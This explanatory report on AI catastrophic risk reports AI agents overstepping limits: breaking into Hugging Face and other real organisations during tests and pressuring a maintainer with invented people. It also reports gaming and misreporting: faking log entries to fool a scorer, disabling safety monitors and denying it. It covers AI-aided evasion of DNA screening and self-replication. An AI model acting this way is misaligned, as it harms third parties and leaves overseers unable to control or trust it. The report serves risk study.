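Viruses of this kind may lead to new treatments for infections. The result matters for risk because a genome has to work as a whole, and AI produced some that did. It doesn't show that the same method would work for a virus that infects people, or that a designer could make such a virus more dangerous on purpose.

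MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes a similar example from chemistry. Researchers took drug-discovery software that normally avoids toxic molecules, set it to seek them instead, and got 40,000 in six hours. The speed is alarming, but the software produced only a list of candidates. Someone would still have to work out which molecules could actually exist, obtain the ingredients, and make and deliver a substance without being poisoned or arrested. Since states and others have already made chemical weapons without AI, a longer list of candidates may not remove the hardest step.

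The misuse Anthropic has disclosed also points towards skilled users. In September 2026 the company reported five cases of people using its models for work that might have supported biological weapons. All were researchers outside the United States, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, and Anthropic banned their accounts. Some requests appear to have come from state laboratories, enikos.gr reports.

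None of this proves that anyone was building a weapon, because legitimate research on dangerous diseases can look much the same. But trials with beginners are weak evidence about users like these, who already have laboratories, materials and training.

### Checks on DNA orders

A genome on a computer can't infect anything. To test it, researchers need physical DNA, which they often order from a company. Many of these companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and ask questions if they find a match. The check works whether a person or an AI system wrote the sequence, so it can stop a design that never went through a chatbot's filter.

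These checks look for resemblance to known threats, so they are less reliable when AI can produce versions that look different. Researchers found this weakness in 2025 by using AI to redesign proteins of concern so that they looked different but might still do the same thing. Screening software missed many of the redesigned proteins until its makers updated it.

Researchers found and partly closed this threat vector before anyone is known to have used it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening tools now detect some sequences that AI has altered, and that the tools will need regular updates as design methods improve. A computer can't fully determine whether a redesigned protein would work.

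Better software also helps only where companies use it. The 2023 US executive order on AI required screening only for federally funded research. In June 2026, scientists and AI company executives signed an open letter in favour of stricter controls, and the United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts gave the rules "tempered praise", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, which summarised a *Science* article. National rules still don't cover suppliers in other countries.

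### Agents that operate biological tools

Running a biological tool takes skills that most people lack. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an agent could do much of this work, which would make existing tools usable by more people without advancing biology.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents for RAND and found that the agents could choose biological tools and begin to use them. This could lower the expertise a person needs. The study doesn't show that an agent can design something that works, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing that next.

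An agent could also weaken controls on individual tools. Some developers restrict access to a tool or leave dangerous data out of its training. The Forum warns that agents may become able to imitate a restricted tool using published research and open-source software, or help restore an ability that the tool's developers removed. In recent experiments, agents could ignore or switch off safeguards built into tools. Most of the tools rated Red in RAND's index are fully open source, which leaves developers little ability to restrict access to them.

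A beginner would still have to do the physical work. But some laboratories use automated equipment to run experiments for outside customers, and the Forum expects these services to reduce the practical skill users need. If an agent could design an experiment, order it and interpret the results, the need for tacit knowledge would be a weaker barrier than it was in the 2025 trial. The laboratory would then become one of the most important places to check who the customer is and what the experiment is for.

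Skilled groups would gain too. An agent that coordinates several tools could let a state programme work with fewer people, which would make it harder to detect. Combining agents with tools can therefore both lower the barriers to entry and increase the maximum harm, and the Forum recommends testing them together. It also wants developers to monitor what an agent does over a whole task, because each step may look harmless by itself.

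Claims about the biological risks of AI agents are mostly predictions. There is no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or made a dangerous organism without supervision, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

### Risk that exists without AI

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued soon after the 2023 executive order that biological risk, even from non-experts, already exists without AI. It said the basic information and resources were available by other means, and that attention to AI could distract governments from older gaps in biosecurity. It also pointed out that rules on research that makes diseases more dangerous didn't clearly define which research they covered.

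CSET was right that AI isn't necessary for an attack, and the 2025 trial fits its argument well, since beginners without AI did about as well as those with it. But the fact that people can cause harm without AI doesn't show that AI adds little, because even a modest uplift adds more risk when the existing risk is higher. A 1.4-fold increase adds 0.04 percentage points if the yearly chance of a catastrophe without AI is 0.1%, but 0.4 points if it is 1%.

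CSET also wrote before agents could operate biological tools and before AI had designed a working viral genome. Its advice to consider each combination of user and tool separately holds up better today than its reassurance about AI. A student with a chatbot, a state laboratory with a genome model and a beginner with an agent face different bottlenecks, and a safeguard that stops one may not affect the others.

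The two sides agree more about remedies than about the size of the risk. Screening DNA orders and controlling certain materials work against attackers whether or not they use AI, so these measures would be worth having even if the fears about AI proved exaggerated. Because no single safeguard can stop everyone, RAND recommends combining restrictions on access to AI, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and preparations to deter and respond to an attack. In November 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to speed up work on vaccines and medicines, and will also try to stop people from using AI to make weapons.

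## When does the AI system itself become the threat?

An AI system becomes the threat when it causes harm nobody asked for while working on a task its users meant to be harmless. During 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to the tests the agents were taking. The known damage was far below every threshold for severe harm, but these were documented cases of a threat vector that had been mostly theoretical.

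### How this differs from misuse

A misuse threat model starts with a person who wants to cause harm, but when the AI system itself is the threat, there is no such person. Suppose a parent asks a teenager to keep his four-year-old sister quiet until dinner, and he gives her biscuits. The biscuits spoil her dinner, although the parent wanted her to eat it and the brother was only doing what he was asked.

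Some safeguards against misuse don't help when the AI system itself is the threat. Identity checks are meant to catch dangerous users, but the user may be one of the developer's own staff. The prospect of arrest doesn't deter an agent. The harm can also begin before release, during training or testing. In the earlier formula for expected successes, N × P, the number of attempts (N) now depends on how many agents are running rather than on how many people want to attack someone. A developer may start tens of thousands of agents for a single experiment.

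To do much damage, an agent has to use tools and work for a long time without help. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used about 73 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in its median run through Zero Energy. Agents that coordinate can also divide work that would be too much for one.

The agent must also tend to pursue its goal by means that nobody authorised. "Goal" here means what the agent's actions and written reasoning are directed at, and doesn't imply that it has feelings. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", like that of a genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. AISI has measured one form of it. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests by doing something forbidden or out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so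 in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specific flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI.

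The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But their reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had reached the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

The agents coordinated extensively. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of the work. Some agents ran experiments to help the rest, even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. If each had decided independently and had a hypothetical 5% chance of joining, about 27 would have taken part instead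 of 480 or more. A tendency that looks rare when agents work alone may therefore spread quickly once they can communicate.

The group also reached milestones that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run. But the group sometimes broke down into conflicts, and in the period METR studied, it never found a general way to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small faked entries that agents made while testing ways to disguise their actions. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people, but people rely on the same records to find out what an agent did.

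According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and exposed a limited amount of private data. OpenAI said customer data and services weren't affected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

OpenAI missed an early chance to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided to let the test continue. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

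This attack is the best evidence that agents can be a threat in their own right, because many of them recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway. It is much weaker evidence about AI models in general, because about 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. METR's investigation also covered only dates that OpenAI chose and seven questions that the two had agreed on. It didn't study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse.

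### Three break-ins by Claude

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. That is a very low rate, about one run in 23,500, but at that rate a million similar runs would produce about 43 cases.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had instructions to find a hidden piece of data and were told they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, had left the connection open. Three models broke into three organisations and responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

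- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Its reasoning described doing this on the real internet as "NOT okay", but then wrongly concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.
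- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. That explanation fits the third case reasonably well but the first poorly. Anthropic also says that its newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three models that each faced a different situation. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the break-in.

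### AISI's incident and its later simulation

AISI had its own incident in late July while testing seven models on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs, but about nine runs each is too few to show that they wouldn't.

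In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm. The rate of nine runs in 43, about 21%, probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack by itself, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

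AISI accepts part of the blame. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access without telling the agents how they could use it. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly but still went out of scope.

A later finding makes it harder to attribute the behaviour to confusion. In October, Anthropic reported that it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), this was true even when Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

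AISI then built a simulation to study such attacks without endangering anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed an attack on outside software that the tested system might rely on. GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of its runs, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%. Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval.

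OpenAI, however, reports that Astra misbehaved less than Sol in its own tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks.

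Both sets of results could be accurate, because a model that attempts fewer attacks can be more dangerous if more of its attempts succeed. A model that attempts an attack in 40% of runs and succeeds in a sixth of those attempts completes one in about 7% of runs. A model that attempts an attack in 35% of runs and succeeds in five-sixths of those attempts completes one in about 29% of runs. Ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned activity more often. The models may also have detected that they were in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

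### Cases outside the main investigations

The table lists seven further cases. The first three are in the Associated Press timeline. The two in early October come from NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*, the one at Epoch AI from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, and the last from Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

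| Date in 2026 | Agent | What it did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Google's Gemini | broke into three companies during a security test | access with guessed or exposed passwords |
| 18 June | an OpenAI agent | entered a portal for Australian Medicare statistics | access to non-public files, but no personal information |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 | sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | marked as spam and never forwarded |
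| 3 October | GPT-6.1 Sol | switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team | a gap in monitoring |
| 6 October | GPT-6 Astra | removed its own monitor, then denied it | a gap in monitoring |
| 20 October | about 40 agents, reportedly Gemini 4 Argon | probed Epoch AI's website for passwords and private records | more than 36,000 requests to a test page in three hours |
| disclosed 18 November | an OpenAI agent | wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly | never ran them |

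These cases are not fully independent. Irregular ran the tests in which Google's, Anthropic's and Meta's models broke into companies, and says Meta's case involved a problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Epoch AI couldn't confirm which model had probed its website. The researchers running that experiment had deliberately given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up.

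The two monitoring cases are more worrying than their small effects suggest, because both happened during ordinary coding work, not hacking tests. OpenAI had told the first agent not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it apparently took this as permission to switch off the security alerts. The company can't yet say whether its models were following instructions too eagerly or have a particular tendency to avoid monitoring. The second case involved Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, so the tendency to go too far isn't limited to the most advanced models, though they can do more damage when it happens.

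Some cases took months to come to light. Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach more than three months after it happened and complained that OpenAI had been too slow to reveal it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the four "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months later. Any count of incidents in late 2026 is therefore probably too low.

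On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were concerned about unauthorised behaviour. The decision doesn't show how often the model misbehaved. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said it had added stricter safeguards that reduce the risk of misuse. These safeguards don't necessarily stop a model from going beyond a legitimate task.

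### Bad testing or a dangerous tendency?

On a less alarming reading, 2026 mostly showed that companies tested their agents carelessly. They gave agents hacking tasks, some of them impossible, with safeguards off and the internet within reach, and the agents did roughly what they had been trained to do. At Hugging Face, the agents sought information about a scorer. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. According to the contents list of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

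People can also be too quick to blame AI. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November, the homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigators traced the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could easily spread to financial markets. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Hugging Face attack met that definition for a few days, since OpenAI was neither directing nor constraining the agents. But the loss of control didn't last. Hugging Face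 cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model.

The deflationary reading explains why the break-ins happened where they did, and it is right about the damage so far, but it doesn't explain why agents kept going after recognising that a target was real or forbidden. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

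Fixing the tests will therefore help, but agents in ordinary use will also encounter impossible tasks, vague instructions and accidental access to other people's systems. Evidence about how training produced the tendency and whether new training removes it would settle much of the disagreement. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine these questions after serious incidents, and each examination could take weeks or months.

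### Could an agent copy itself and keep going?

The agents in these cases ran on computers that their developers could switch off. Autonomous replication would remove that safeguard. An agent would have to copy its parameters to computers outside the developer's control, start the copy there and keep it running undetected. It would also need money or stolen computing power, because a leading model needs a lot of specialised hardware.

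No agent is known to have done this outside a test. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of its three incidents. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication in Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 tests, but testing the steps separately doesn't prove that a model could survive people's attempts to shut it down.

But an agent's code can spread without the model itself. Mythos 5's package ran on 15 systems while the model stayed where it was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

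The evidence supports only parts of that forecast. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack for days, and the Astra models have since broken into a better-protected test network. But taking over much of the internet would require beating thousands of different defenders and staying ahead of their repairs, and the July agents held on to one company's servers for less than three days.

### AI that speeds up AI research

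AI systems can also raise risk indirectly by helping to build their successors. Automated AI research could shorten the time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and its widespread availability. Defenders would have less time to notice every other threat, including biological threats and cyberattacks.

The overall gain depends on how much of the research AI can do. If it handles a share a of the work and does that share s times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by

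1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make research only five times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 20% at their usual speed. But a 3.6-fold speedup would be a very large change for anyone assessing risks, because a threat assessment that took three months to write would be behind by what is now almost 11 months of progress.

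METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a small example of such acceleration. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing. The agents wrote more than 1,000 pages of analysis. METR says the work would have been completely infeasible in six days without them.

But the agents were poor researchers in other ways. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. People also had to check the results, and slow remaining work like this limits the gain in the formula.

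The agents in the attack are also evidence for both sides. They ran what amounted to a research programme, with shared tools, delegated projects and experiments, and made progress that a single agent probably couldn't have made. But more agents and computing power don't help much if the whole group is working on the wrong problem, and these agents spent days trying to get past a check that OpenAI wasn't running.

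The pace of progress is also hard to measure. METR (2026) started to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but found that the result depended heavily on METR's judgement calls. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy much sooner than AISI had expected. This shows that abilities can advance faster than the tests for them, but it doesn't show that AI research caused the speed-up.

If AI does more of the work, it will probably do more of the checking too. METR noticed that its analysis agents often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that its analysis agents were lying, but it couldn't rule that out. The model doing the analysis was one of the two that had taken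 part in the attack.

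## How are threat vectors found that no framework lists?

People find unlisted threat vectors by reasoning about possible disasters, testing models without a fixed target, studying real incidents, asking experts and writing scenarios. All of these methods can miss threats, and companies' published frameworks commit them to very little of this work. A newly found threat may lead to no action, because companies usually build tests and safeguards only for threats that meet their criteria.

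### How a risk gets onto OpenAI's list

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk must meet five criteria to join them, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
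- **Severe:** the harm could reach OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm at that scale, with those people or at that cost using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a researcher describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They said the group had used leading AI models since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier, work out new tactics and study failed attacks.

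This risk is plausible, since former members have described it happening. It is at least partly measurable, because Anthropic has tested its models on conventional weapons and on choosing military targets. The deaths are immediate and irreversible. But better bombs probably won't kill thousands of extra people in one attack, and separate attacks over several years don't obviously count as a single catastrophe. Whether the risk is net new depends on how it is described, because terrorist bombs are old but a group that no longer needs a trained bomb-maker might be new. So the risk probably fails the severity criterion and may fail the novelty criterion, even though people are already dying in attacks of this kind.

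Requiring risks to be measurable excludes harms that depend on society as much as on a model. OpenAI can test whether a model writes a working exploit, but no test of a single model shows whether AI is concentrating power in a few companies or governments.

The word "instantaneous" excludes slow harms that people could still repair, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. If so, the harm may never occur on a particular day. A slow harm can still qualify if it is irremediable. Concentrated power might be irremediable, because the people who hold it can resist losing it, but OpenAI would still need a way to measure it.

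### The waiting list

OpenAI puts some abilities that don't meet the criteria into "research categories", which serve as a waiting list. The five categories are acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately doing badly in tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and helping someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. The last is included even though a nuclear attack would easily be severe enough. OpenAI says work on it involves classified information, which may make testing harder.

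For each category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests, share summaries where feasible, and review the findings periodically. Some categories already affect its decisions. For example, once a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against a misaligned model.

OpenAI's category for long periods of undirected action covers a model that can carry out something like a cyberattack by itself. The company's agents did much of this at Hugging Face in July 2026, 15 months after it published the category. OpenAI had foreseen the danger but failed to stop the attack.

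### What the different methods can find

Suppose a parent wants to know how a four-year-old might spoil her dinner. The parent may work backward from the spoiled dinner and think of the sweets in a visitor's bag as well as the biscuit tin. Or the parent may start from the child's newest ability, opening doors, and think of the neighbour's kitchen. Watching the child for an afternoon might reveal that she trades toys for biscuits with her brother.

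| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Working backwards from a harm | ordinary failures that combine into a disaster | harms nobody has imagined |
| Working forwards from a new ability | new uses for something a model has just learned | harms that need several systems or institutions to fail |
| Open-ended testing | behaviour nobody thought to ask about | routes that need real materials, victims or months of work |
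| Incident reports and threat intelligence | routes that people or agents have already used | undetected routes and unprecedented harms |
| Expert surveys | which known risks worry specialists most | risks missing from the questionnaire |
| Scenario exercises | how mistakes by different people could combine | events outside the writers' assumptions |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) works backwards from the most extreme harms, including human extinction and permanent loss of human control over society. It examines what conditions would allow these harms and why safeguards and attempts at recovery might fail. The possible causes it covers include a single rogue system, malicious users, competition between companies, and institutions that depend too heavily on AI. An analyst who started from one model's abilities could easily overlook that dependence.

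Anthropic's tests of conventional weapons are an example of working forwards. The company found that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously only a few highly trained experts could do. None of OpenAI's tracked or research categories is about conventional weapons. This method is difficult because a general-purpose model gains many abilities at once, and someone has to guess which to follow up.

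Open-ended testing requires fewer guesses about what to look for. While testing something else, OpenAI learned that its agents would set up an improvised message board. But failing to find a new threat this way doesn't show that none exists.

Fieldwork can find uses of AI that someone listing catastrophic weapons would never think of. Former Boko Haram members said they had used AI to master jumping motorcycles over defensive trenches. They also said AI had played an important role in learning to turn drones into weapons, so small improvements can add up to a new ability. The interviews are limited evidence because they cover one group and can't show how much its fighters would have learned without AI.

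Methods for tracking human attackers work less well on AI agents. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines the Diamond Model, which analysts use to connect an attacker with their tools, infrastructure and victims. Analysts normally learn about attackers from their associates, infer their motives from their beliefs, and have weeks or months to follow a campaign. An agent has no human associates, its aims come from training that outsiders may not be able to see, and it could gather resources within hours. An agent's written reasoning can help investigators, as it did when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, but usually only the developer has those records.

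### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October, applies this method to a terrorist attack. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, describes two hypothetical attacks, and makes nine falsifiable predictions.

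An attack counts as major here if it meets the thresholds in California's SB 53, so the exercise covers many attacks that OpenAI wouldn't count as severe.

In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper says he expects the first major attack to be biological, chemical or cyber, and to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, add filters, and monitor users. But someone can train away an open-weight model's refusals for a few thousand dollars at most. Casper says a search of Hugging Face turns up about 15,000 models that people have altered this way, though most are probably far from the frontier.

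These predictions are more useful than a general warning because they could turn out to be wrong. If the first major attack used a radiological weapon, or a closed model with excellent safeguards, Casper would have to explain what he had missed. But nobody can check the predictions until that attack happens, and one attack is weak evidence about the next.

The pre-mortem is also better suited to finding new routes to harm than new kinds of harm. Casper's three kinds of attack are the ones that companies and government institutes already worry about most. Because the exercise is about terrorism, it leaves out cases where an AI agent causes harm while trying to finish a legitimate task.

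In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that analysts look further beyond what they already know by systematically writing and refining catastrophic scenarios, because nobody can assign a probability to a catastrophe that nobody has described. They call the habit of judging future risks only by past experience the "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet.

However, a detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is. If a story depends on five independent details that are each 50% likely, the chance that all five come true is about 3%. Scenarios help people notice possible threats, but they are a poor way to judge how likely those threats are.

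### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 types of AI risk, in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own answers.

The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments took no extra precautions. The table shows four of the highest-rated risks.

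| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no extra precautions | With cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with precautions. Three of the five risks that did so were mostly slow, social harms that OpenAI's criteria tend to exclude.

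The percentages are much less reliable than they look. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, so each figure comes from between 34 and 163 people. Some had volunteered for the survey, perhaps because they were already worried. Experts also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and use the 10% line only to compare risks. False information, for example, scored 12.8%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so it could easily belong below the line.

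The result also doesn't mean that a catastrophe is almost certain. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if they were independent and 10% if they all happened together or not at all. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about this combined chance, but they think the catastrophes are probably correlated.

The survey could rank known risks but was a poor way to discover new ones, because its 24 risk types came from an existing database that sorted risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The types are also much broader than threat vectors. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers cases as different as a government building autonomous weapons and one person misusing a chatbot.

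The way a survey defines harm also affects the order of the list. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all respondents could name their three greatest concerns, but twentieth when experts in the subject rated its severity. The people who named it may have been worried about something the severity scale didn't capture.

### How persuasion left one list and joined another

In December 2023, OpenAI's first framework gave persuasion its own risk levels, as it did cyberattack. OpenAI dropped persuasion 16 months later, but Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared 12 companies and found that only Google DeepMind covered all four areas they looked for: manipulation, cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research.

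OpenAI then published a second framework on 28 May 2026 to show how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). This framework covers harmful manipulation, including election interference. But OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't track persuasion, the foundation of its approach.

In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Andrew Maynard finds little evidence that the danger of manipulation suddenly grew while it was off OpenAI's list of risks. He thinks it returned because regulators had begun to influence the list. He also notes that OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and less developed than its work on other risks.

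Researchers can measure at least some kinds of persuasion, as Shanghai AI Lab did in its tests. It is much harder to judge whether a change in opinion meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. For example, there is no agreed way to express the harm in deaths or dollars if AI manipulation decided an election. Even a serious harm is unlikely to get onto a list that counts only deaths and money if people can't easily convert it into either.

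OpenAI's decision is arguably reasonable, because a framework that can stop a release needs clear thresholds, and the company said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations. Maynard replies that these measures are at the company's discretion, with no published thresholds, pre-agreed responses or public record of changes.

OpenAI could have avoided much of this disagreement by making persuasion a research category. These categories are meant for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria, and persuasion seems to fit well. OpenAI would then have kept developing threat models and tests without an unclear threshold holding up releases.

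### What companies promise to do about unknown risks

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

The scores for new risks were even lower. All 12 companies scored 10% or less both on committing to a process for identifying unknown kinds of risk and on feeding the results of adversarial testing back into their threat models. OpenAI's research categories don't solve this problem, because they classify risks that someone has already noticed.

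Ten of the 12 also scored 0–10% on having a way to bring newly found risks into their assessments. Meta scored 75% because its framework allows for entirely new kinds of risk and commits the company to tests for new threat scenarios. But the process starts only when a model can enable a whole threat scenario, so a model that removed just one bottleneck might not trigger it, even if an attacker could manage the other steps.

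The scores cover only written promises, so they may be unfair to a company that does more than it publishes. For example, Anthropic described open-ended adversarial testing in 2022, but its framework did not commit the company to continue that testing. Anthropic replaced the framework in February 2026, after the assessment. On the other hand, a company can easily drop voluntary work when a release is urgent, and outsiders may never know.

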